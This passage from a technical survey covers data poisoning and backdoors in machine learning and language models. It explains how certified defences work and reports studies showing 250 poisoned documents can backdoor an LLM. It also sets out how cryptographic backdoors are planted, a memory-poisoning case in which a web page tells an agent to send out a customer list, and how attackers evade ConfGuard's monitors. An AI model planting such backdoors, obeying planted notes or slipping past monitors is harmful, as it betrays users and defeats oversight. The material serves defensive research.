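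For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. The gradient for an example with label y is θ − y, and α is 0.5. Training starts at θ = 0, every batch has four examples with the label 2, and the attacker may replace one example in each batch. An arbitrary label could make the gradient as large as the attacker likes, so the training program clips every gradient to the range [−4, 4].

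In the first update, each of the three clean examples has a gradient of −2. With the attacker's example at its extremes, the average lies between (−6 − 4)/4 = −2.5 and (−6 + 4)/4 = −0.5, so θ ends up between 0.25 and 1.25. The second update starts from that range:

| After update | θ without poisoning | Values the attacker can actually cause | Range that the method calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
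| 2 | 1.5 | 0.41 to 2.03 | 0.03 to 2.41 |

The second range is too wide because θ appears twice in the update, once as the old value and once inside the gradient. The method allows the old value to be 1.25 while the gradient is calculated at 0.25. The result is still safe to rely on. The engineers can use it to prove that the prediction is positive, but not that it stays below 2.2, although this is also true.

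After training, the method checks a prediction against every combination of parameters in the final ranges. A theorem guarantees that no permitted poisoning can produce a worse prediction than the worst of these combinations. The guarantee assumes that the starting parameters, the order of the examples and settings such as α are the same with and without the attack. An inserted message that pushed later messages into different batches would break the assumption about order.

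Larger networks add further slack because the method picks the most damaging examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that the guarantees generally weaken as a network grows and improve with larger batches, in which each poisoned example counts for less.

They compared the method with voting on MNIST, against an attacker who changes labels. To get useful results with ten classes, they first reduced each image to 32 numbers. Their method took a few seconds, while the voting results they used for comparison came from 3,000 models and would have taken about 20 hours. Voting gave stronger guarantees in every test, though.

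They also applied it to scans of the retina, using a network with two convolutional layers (layers that look for local patterns in an image) and a layer of 100 units. They had trained the network on other scans, then retrained only its final layer to recognise another kind of abnormality. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 of the 6,000 images in a batch could have wrong labels. They also retrained the last few layers of a network that predicts steering angle from driving footage, and the bounds on its error grew as they allowed more wrong labels.

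A certificate against backdoors has to cover the trigger as well as the poisoned training data. This was much harder for the retinal scans, where allowing very small changes to the scans given to the trained network brought certified accuracy below 50%, even without poisoning.

### Exact answers for very small models

A certificate that fails may mean that an attack exists, or only that the ranges were too wide. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove this doubt by writing the whole of training as one optimisation problem. Its unknowns include:

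- a yes-or-no value for each training example, which decides whether the attacker changes it, with at most n of them set to yes
- the changed examples themselves
- every parameter after each update
- the finished model's answers to a set of test inputs

Equations connect these unknowns exactly as training would, and a solver looks for the values that cause the most wrong answers. Every solution it finds is a working attack. It also calculates an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals that limit, the solver has proved that no attack can do more. In the terms used for the sorted list, the solver determines whether an attack is sufficient and, if so, supplies the values.

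The difference in precision can be large. In the 2025 paper, Sosnin, Wicker and their colleagues trained a model with ten parameters on 128 points and allowed the attacker to reverse one label. Carrying ranges from update to update took two seconds and gave a total width of about 340, while calculating the exact ranges took 54 minutes and gave a total width of about 15.

The 2026 experiments were also tiny. Each used a model with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a data set of 100 training points in two interlocking crescents, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could reverse no more than five labels. When the attacker could reverse more, the solver still produced a valid upper limit on the damage, but the worst attack might do less damage than that limit. The faster methods certified nothing on these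 data sets, which are so small that each poisoned example has a large influence.

### How little poison is enough

Attackers can realistically get examples into very large data sets. Some of these data sets are lists of web addresses whose contents each user downloads, and an attacker can buy addresses that have lapsed. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two data sets, each with hundreds of millions of images.

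Poisoning a language model may require far less data than that. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main experiments, each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

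A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but 250 did for every size of model, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier studies had usually assumed that an attacker needs a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

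The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned the data for later fine-tuning. The study does not show that every backdoor needs so little poisoned data. Gibberish is easy to teach and notice, and the researchers do not know whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for subtler aims, such as inserting flaws into computer code.

None of the methods for certifying stable predictions comes close to covering 250 documents in a model of this size. For voting to tolerate 250 insertions, the winning answer must lead by 501 votes, or 500 if ties go in its favour. Even if all the models agreed, this would take about 500 of them, each trained on about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens, which is less than a tenth of what the smallest model in the study was trained on. The models would also have to vote on each token of a reply.

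The ranges in *Abstract Gradient Training* face a different obstacle, the number of possible outputs. The method already worked poorly with ten digits, and a language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary that can have 100,000 entries. The exact method needs a separate copy of every parameter for every update, which is impractical for models with billions of parameters. The certified percentages of poisoned data can be much higher than 0.00016%, but they apply to small models and simple tasks.

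### Checking the finished model

Engineers can avoid the question of where the training data came from by proving a property of the finished model, as researchers have done for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Such a proof applies to the network's actual parameters, so it could not exist if poisoning had made the property false.

Chlipala's argument is therefore sound for a safe model. It requires the learned component to be an implementation detail, which is the case when engineers can state the specification without mentioning the data. The proof covers only the specified property, so it does not rule out backdoors that the property allows.

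Engineers can sometimes rule out a whole family of image triggers. For example, they might prove that a network still recognises a particular handwritten 7 after any change to a small square in the corner. This rules out every trigger that fits in that square, but not a faint pattern across the whole image. The proof also applies only to that image, not to other handwritten 7s.

For a language model, the trigger can be any phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five tokens, so nobody can try them all. A proof would have to cover them all at once, and it would also need a formula for the bad outputs. Such a formula is easy to write for gibberish but very hard to write for a subtle flaw in a program.

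### Undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, even with full access to the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that such backdoors exist under common cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker trains the model and then hands it to a customer, and so has more power than someone who contributes a few training examples.

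"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker, who supplies the model to a customer, adds a step that treats part of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. To find an input on which the altered and original models differ, the customer would have to forge a signature, so practical testing will not reveal the backdoor. However, a customer who can read the model's code might notice the extra step.

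Their other result covers customers who can inspect everything, but only for certain simple networks. In one kind, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training changes only the final layer. The attacker uses honest data and the correct training algorithm, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Knowing the pattern lets the attacker change the network's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. To distinguish the network from an honest one, a customer who doesn't know the pattern would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, even if the customer has the training data as well as the network.

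The attack would satisfy a specification of correct training, since the program does exactly what the algorithm prescribes with the numbers it receives. A verifier that took the starting parameters from the trainer would also accept the attack when checking a record like Liu and Sharma's. To prevent this, the random numbers would have to come from someone other than the trainer, or from a procedure that the trainer cannot influence.

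The theorem also limits what can be proved efficiently about finished models. Suppose an efficient, sound tool could prove, for honest networks of this kind, that no small change to an input alters the answer. It could never prove this about a network with the backdoor, because the claim would be false. Anyone could then tell the two apart by running the tool, which contradicts the theorem. So no efficient, sound tool can regularly certify even the honest networks against changes of that size. A slow, exact solver might still certify a small network, and any proof it found would be valid.

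A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for this. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear function f, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user chooses r at random, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. The method requires knowing that the correct answers have such a simple structure, and no such structure is known for correct replies to questions in English.

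## Learned components inside a verified system

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, but engineers can prove things about the system around it. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, Chlipala uses this to extend his argument to poisoned training data. The argument applies as long as the specification does not mention the learned component and engineers have separated that component cleanly from the rest of the system. Chlipala adds that much of current deep learning instead relies on the learned component to meet the specification, although nobody can prove in advance that it won't do something surprising.

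A specification can depend on a model without mentioning it. "The agent buys what its user would want" says nothing about a model, but if a model chooses the goods, its choices determine whether the specification holds. It is more useful to ask what the proof has to know about the model. Let m be the model and P_m the system that contains it, and assume that A holds. There are three possibilities:

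- **The proof needs nothing from the model.** It shows [P_m]G for every m. It therefore covers every output that any model could give, and poisoning cannot cause a violation.
- **The proof needs the model to have some property H.** It shows [P_m]G only for models with H. Poisoning may produce a model without H, unless engineers prove H for the finished model.
- **The specification holds only if the model behaves well, and nobody can prove that it does.** Chlipala's argument starts from a proof, so it does not apply here.

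### A shopping agent with a gate

A household might use an agent to shop online. The agent's language model reads the household's requests, compares products and proposes orders, but it cannot contact a shop. A short program, the gate, either places or refuses each proposed order. Engineers can verify the gate while allowing the model to propose anything, just as Xiang and colleagues allowed an attacked sensor to report any number.

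Suppose the household may spend £200 a month, and s is the amount spent so far. When the model proposes an order with price p, the gate places it only if s + p ≤ 200, and then adds p to s. Since s starts at 0 and no order can take it above 200, the limit holds whatever the model proposes.

This proof applies to real money only if p is the real price. If the model supplies p, a poisoned model can output £20 for a television that costs £900, or even −£500, which would make room for more orders. The gate therefore has to get the price from the shop, which becomes part of the trusted base.

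A poisoned model can still spend the whole £200 on goods that nobody wants, which the specification doesn't cover. For instance, a backdoor might make the model prefer any seller whose product descriptions contain a certain phrase.

Chlipala mentions a stricter rule for shopping agents, under which they may place only orders that the user has explicitly approved. If the model reads the user's replies and tells the gate that the user agreed, the proof depends on the model reporting this correctly, and a poisoned model might not. But if the gate itself shows the user the item, seller and price and waits for a button press, the proof doesn't depend on the model. The approval must apply only to that order, or the model could get approval for a £10 cable and then order a £100 one. A poisoned model can still recommend a bad product persuasively enough for the user to approve it.

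Chlipala uses these rules to discuss an agent that keeps repeating its last order. This bug violates even a spending limit, because the repeated order could be enormous. A proof that the limit holds therefore rules out the bug in the code that places the orders. If the model instead keeps proposing the same £60 lamp, a gate that enforces only the spending limit allows three orders and blocks the fourth.

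Some requirements depend on how the learned component behaves. Suppose a household uses at most five packs of coffee a week, and a small neural network sets the order every Sunday. If deliveries arrive immediately, the household never runs out as long as each order brings the stock up to at least five packs. Poisoned records might make the network order nothing when exactly three packs are left. Engineers could probably prove that the trained network always orders enough, because it is so small. They could also let the gate increase any order that is too small, and the proof that the household never runs out would then not depend on the network.

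The coffee can still run out if the language model has already spent the £200 on lamps, because the gate then blocks the coffee order. To prove that the system meets both requirements, the engineers would have to make the gate set aside money for coffee.

No such repair exists for the requirement "buys what the user would want". Nobody knows how to write this requirement as a formula, so the gate cannot check it and engineers cannot prove that the model meets it.

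### Memory poisoned through permitted writes

Many language-model agents save notes in one session and read them in later ones. An attacker can poison these notes without touching the training data. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves this as a note in its own words. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list.

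If engineers had proved that the memory store always returns exactly what the agent saved, the store would still meet this specification throughout the attack. A buffer overflow in seL4 would need a flaw that the proof excludes, but here the agent had permission to write the note, and the store returned it unchanged. The attack is therefore tolerated, and the specification does not cover the harm. The same is true of a correct document store that outsiders can add documents to.

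The note is dangerous for the same reason as an SQL injection. The store holds it as data, but the agent may follow it as an instruction. A language model has no fixed boundary between data and instructions, so proving more about the store cannot remove the problem.

### What information-flow rules guarantee

Information-flow rules label data according to how far the system may trust it, and limit what untrusted data can influence. A strict version is called noninterference. If t stands for the trusted inputs, and u and u′ for any two sets of untrusted inputs, it requires:

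actions(t, u) = actions(t, u′)

Noninterference can ensure that an attacker who changes a web page cannot change anything the agent does. It can also protect secrets, by requiring that what an outsider observes stays the same when only the secret changes.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for every agent program in its small formal language, including programs that call a language model. It contrasts this with FIDES, an earlier system whose secrecy guarantee does not cover choices that depend on secrets. For example, a program might email "yes" if a secret number is even and "no" if it is odd. The program never copies the number into the email, but the recipient learns whether it is even. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions about the number would reveal any value up to a million.

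Strict noninterference would prevent much useful work, because a shopping agent has to react to what web pages say about products. Louck therefore proposes a rule that lets untrusted information lead to an action after an independent check:

1. When the agent saves a note, a monitor outside the model records whether it came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. The monitor goes by the channel through which the information arrived and ignores its content.
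2. Anything derived from an untrusted source remains untrusted. A summary of a web page is untrusted however harmless it looks, and so is the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.
3. Before an important action such as a payment, the monitor checks whether an untrusted note suggested the key value, such as the account number. If so, it requires confirmation from at least two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action.

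In the backup example, the address came from a web page, so the agent cannot send the list there without confirmation or approval. Repeating the address on a hundred web pages wouldn't help the attacker, because none of them is a trusted source.

Louck used a model checker to explore a small version of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The rule held in all 3,270 reachable states, and a further argument, done partly by hand, extends this result to any number of notes and sessions. Rules that judge a note by its content, or by a record of what the agent derived it from, failed when the agent saved untrusted text, paraphrased it and then acted on it.

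Louck also tested the rule with eight language models from six companies. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, both directly and when the attacker had disguised where the information came from:

| Defence | Direct attack | Disguised origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judge the note's content | 0% | 68% |
| Trace how the agent derived the note | 0% | 47% |
| Track information within one session only | 84% | 68% |
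| Louck's rule | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow from the rule whenever the labels are correct, so they are less impressive than they look. The other rows depend on Louck's own versions of the competing defences. A test with Mem0, a memory framework already in use, is more informative because Mem0 rewrites the notes it stores. The labels survived the rewriting, and the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero.

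All five configurations allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Louck's rule required the user to approve legitimate actions that lacked this confirmation, which could burden users of an agent that mostly works with web pages. Filtering by content did worse in a separate test, where a filter strict enough to stop every disguised attack also blocked every legitimate action.

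The guarantee depends on correct labels, so an attacker who takes over a trusted tool can get false information labelled as trusted. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the agent tells its user, so a poisoned note can still make the agent recommend a bad supplier, and the user may then approve the payment.

The published algorithm also does not protect against a poisoned model, because it blocks an account number suggested by an untrusted note but allows one the model produced by itself. Elsewhere, Louck describes a stricter gate that requires the number to come from a trusted source or be independently confirmed. Only the stricter gate would stop a model whose training data had taught it the attacker's account number.

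### Checking an agent against the physics of an engine

Rules about where information came from cannot detect a false number from a trusted sensor. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that schedule maintenance. In its main tests, a neural network uses sensor readings to estimate how many more cycles a jet engine can run. A language model combines the estimate with passages from manuals and orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action.

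The attacker can plant text in the manuals, change the sensor readings by a limited amount, or do both. ConfGuard has a separate check for each channel.

To detect false sensor readings, the system compares each estimate of an engine's remaining life with the engine's history. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. Suppose recent estimates imply that 70 cycles are left and the tolerance is 18 cycles. An estimate of 55 passes, but an estimate of 30 goes to a human. The engineers choose the tolerance using records of unattacked engines, so that on average no more than, say, 5% of such an engine's readings go to a human.

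To detect planted text, ConfGuard compares the language model's decision with a fixed rule. The rule turns the estimate into a range that extends about 28 cycles either side. An estimate of 70 gives a range of 42 to 98, for which the rule requires an inspection. A planted bulletin might cause the model to order immediate maintenance while still reporting the estimate correctly as 70. A check on the number alone would pass this order, but ConfGuard rejects it because it doesn't match the rule. ConfGuard then gives the model one chance to correct the decision before calling a human.

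The published rule seems to contain a mistake. It requires immediate maintenance only if the top of the range is below 25 cycles, which with these numbers means an estimate below about −3 cycles. As written, the rule would never require immediate maintenance for a failing engine, and it would override a language model that recommended it. Another calculation in the paper uses the bottom of the range, so the experiments probably did too.

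ConfGuard's trusted base includes the monitor's code, the fixed rule, the calibration data and the neural network that makes the estimates. An attacker who poisoned the network's training data would break the assumption that the network can be trusted. The poisoned network might overestimate a failing engine's remaining life by a constant amount from the start. Its estimates would then fall at the expected rate and pass the comparison with the engine's history.

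Arunkumar and colleagues tested the history check on 10,196 short stretches of data from 100 simulated engines. They assumed an attacker who knows every threshold and falsifies one estimate without being detected. When the monitor only checked that estimates stayed within a fixed range, this attacker could cause needless maintenance in 52.9% of cases with a healthy engine and prevent any action in 15.1% of cases with a failing one. Comparing estimates with the engine's history reduced these figures to 4.6% and zero.

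An idealised attacker who changes the estimate a little at each step does much better, and could cause needless maintenance in 63.8% of cases. The monitor adds every estimate that passes to the history it uses to judge the next one, so the attacker can corrupt its memory through permitted writes. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles lowered the figure to 48.0%, but an interval of 50 cycles gave 65.5%, because the reference was then too old to be useful.

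With a language model making the decisions, the attacks succeeded this often:

| Protection | Planted text | False sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt only | 29% | 54% |
| History check | 26% | 8% |
| Decision check | 0% | 88% |
| Both checks | 0% | 12% |

Used alone, the decision check made sensor attacks more successful. Given a false estimate, the language model often chose an inspection, which did no harm. The check rejected this choice and made the model order the immediate maintenance that the false estimate called for. A check that correctly enforces a rule can therefore increase the damage from a corrupted input.

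Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that the zero success rates for planted text hold by definition, because they count an attack as successful only if it changes the decision from the one the rule requires, and the check rejects exactly those decisions. Attacks that used planted text to change other parts of the order, such as the part number, succeeded in 16% of cases with both checks and 18% with the prompt alone. Adding a check on where the information came from stopped these attacks too.

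### Satisfying a safety rule by stopping the service

Because ConfGuard sends suspicious cases to a human, an attacker can disrupt it by making every case look suspicious, which is called forced abstention. In one test, false sensor readings sent 96.1% of decisions to a human. The agent issued no wrong orders, so it satisfied any rule that forbids them, but it made almost no decisions itself.

Arunkumar and colleagues allow half an hour of human work for each decision sent to a person. Without an attack, 8% of decisions in their tests with a language model went to a person. By their figures, a plant that makes 100 decisions a day would need about four hours of human work a day normally and 48 hours under attack.

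Poisoned training data can have the same effect. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied systems that use a prediction only if a certifier can prove that no small change to the input would alter it. Otherwise, the system uses a fallback, such as a person. They planted backdoors that stop the certifier from finding a proof when the input contains a trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of predictions with a certificate by up to 95 percentage points. Every certificate the system still issued was valid. Tests before deployment would not reveal the backdoor, because the test inputs would not contain the trigger.

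A system that makes no decisions satisfies a rule that every decision must pass a check. Engineers could add a requirement that the system handle 90% of requests without human help, which forced abstention would violate. But to prove that the system meets this requirement, they would usually need to know something about the model. A proof that covers every possible model can show that the system does nothing forbidden, but it can show that the system does something useful only if a part other than the model can do the work. For example, the coffee gate can increase an order itself, and a car's controller can brake without a sensor.

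Arunkumar and colleagues point out that forced abstention is at least obvious to the operator, while an attack that succeeds in changing a decision may go unnoticed. They suggest limiting how many cases can go to a human, but have not tested this. Such a limit would not remove the problem, because the service still stops if the remaining cases wait, and the safety rule no longer holds if they go ahead unchecked.

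### Guaranteed safe AI

The shopping gate needs to know little about the world except prices. A gate that prevents harm to people would have to predict the effects of an AI system's actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with three components for this purpose:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
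- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it does not

In A → [P]G, the world model is part of P. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top, engineers need no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The £200 limit comes close to this because it depends only on correct prices.

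People may be unable to write an accurate model of something as complex as an economy or an ecosystem by hand, so a machine would have to learn one. If an attacker corrupted the training data, the proof would remain valid, but it would be based on an inaccurate model. For example, the specification might limit how toxic a new medicine can be, while the world model wrongly predicts that a poison is harmless.

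Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent their own uncertainty. They calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule that has to hold for n steps will hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The bound is less reassuring when someone has planted an error. A model might be wrong in only one situation in a million, but an attacker who knows which one can try to create that situation.

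Learning from data by the rules of probability doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose a world model initially assigns equal probability to two theories about a compound. If the compound is harmless, 1% of tests show ill effects, and if it is toxic, 50% do. After ten genuine tests, five of them with ill effects, the model calculates that the toxic theory is about ten million times as likely as the harmless one. If an attacker then adds 40 forged tests without ill effects, the model calculates that the harmless theory is about 70,000 times as likely as the toxic one. A model that allowed for forged records would be less confident, but someone would have to build that possibility into it.

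Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that adequate world models are possible even without an attacker. Nobody can simulate a whole human body accurately or measure its starting state in enough detail, so the critics expect estimates of the risk of harm at best. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that accurate models are possible. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

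The reply about explicit beliefs is the more convincing one, especially against anyone who would rely on testing instead, because testing also depends on the future resembling the test conditions and can miss a backdoor. But stating an assumption is useful only if people can check it. Experts can examine why a causal model treats a compound as harmless, but they may find no such reasoning to examine in a trained simulator. Even if accurate models are possible, a particular model may have been tampered with.

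The definition allows a set of world models, which could help. If engineers trained five models on data from separate sources and verified the system against all five, the guarantee would hold as long as one of them was accurate. An attacker would have to corrupt all five to get a harmful action approved. However, an attacker who corrupted just one could make that model predict disaster from every action, and the verifier would then approve nothing.

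The specification may contain learned parts too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a formula could use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. If a trained network decides what counts as harm, poisoning its training data changes G itself, and a proof could succeed because the network no longer recognises a certain injury as harm. Chlipala's argument applies only to learned parts that the specification does not mention, so it does not cover such specifications.

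Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would mostly keep neural networks out of the finished system because the inner workings of language models seem "far too messy" for easy verification. They expect networks to discover knowledge, write programs and find proofs, while the powerful systems people deploy would generally be ordinary code. Each program would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and secure hardware would run only programs with such a proof.

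If the proof checker and the hardware worked correctly, a poisoned network could not get a program that violates its specification to run. It could still write one that misuses whatever freedom the specification leaves, as the shopping model does with its £200. Such misuse matters less when the specification is easy to state, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Their plan also requires ordinary code to match what neural networks can do, an expectation they call controversial.
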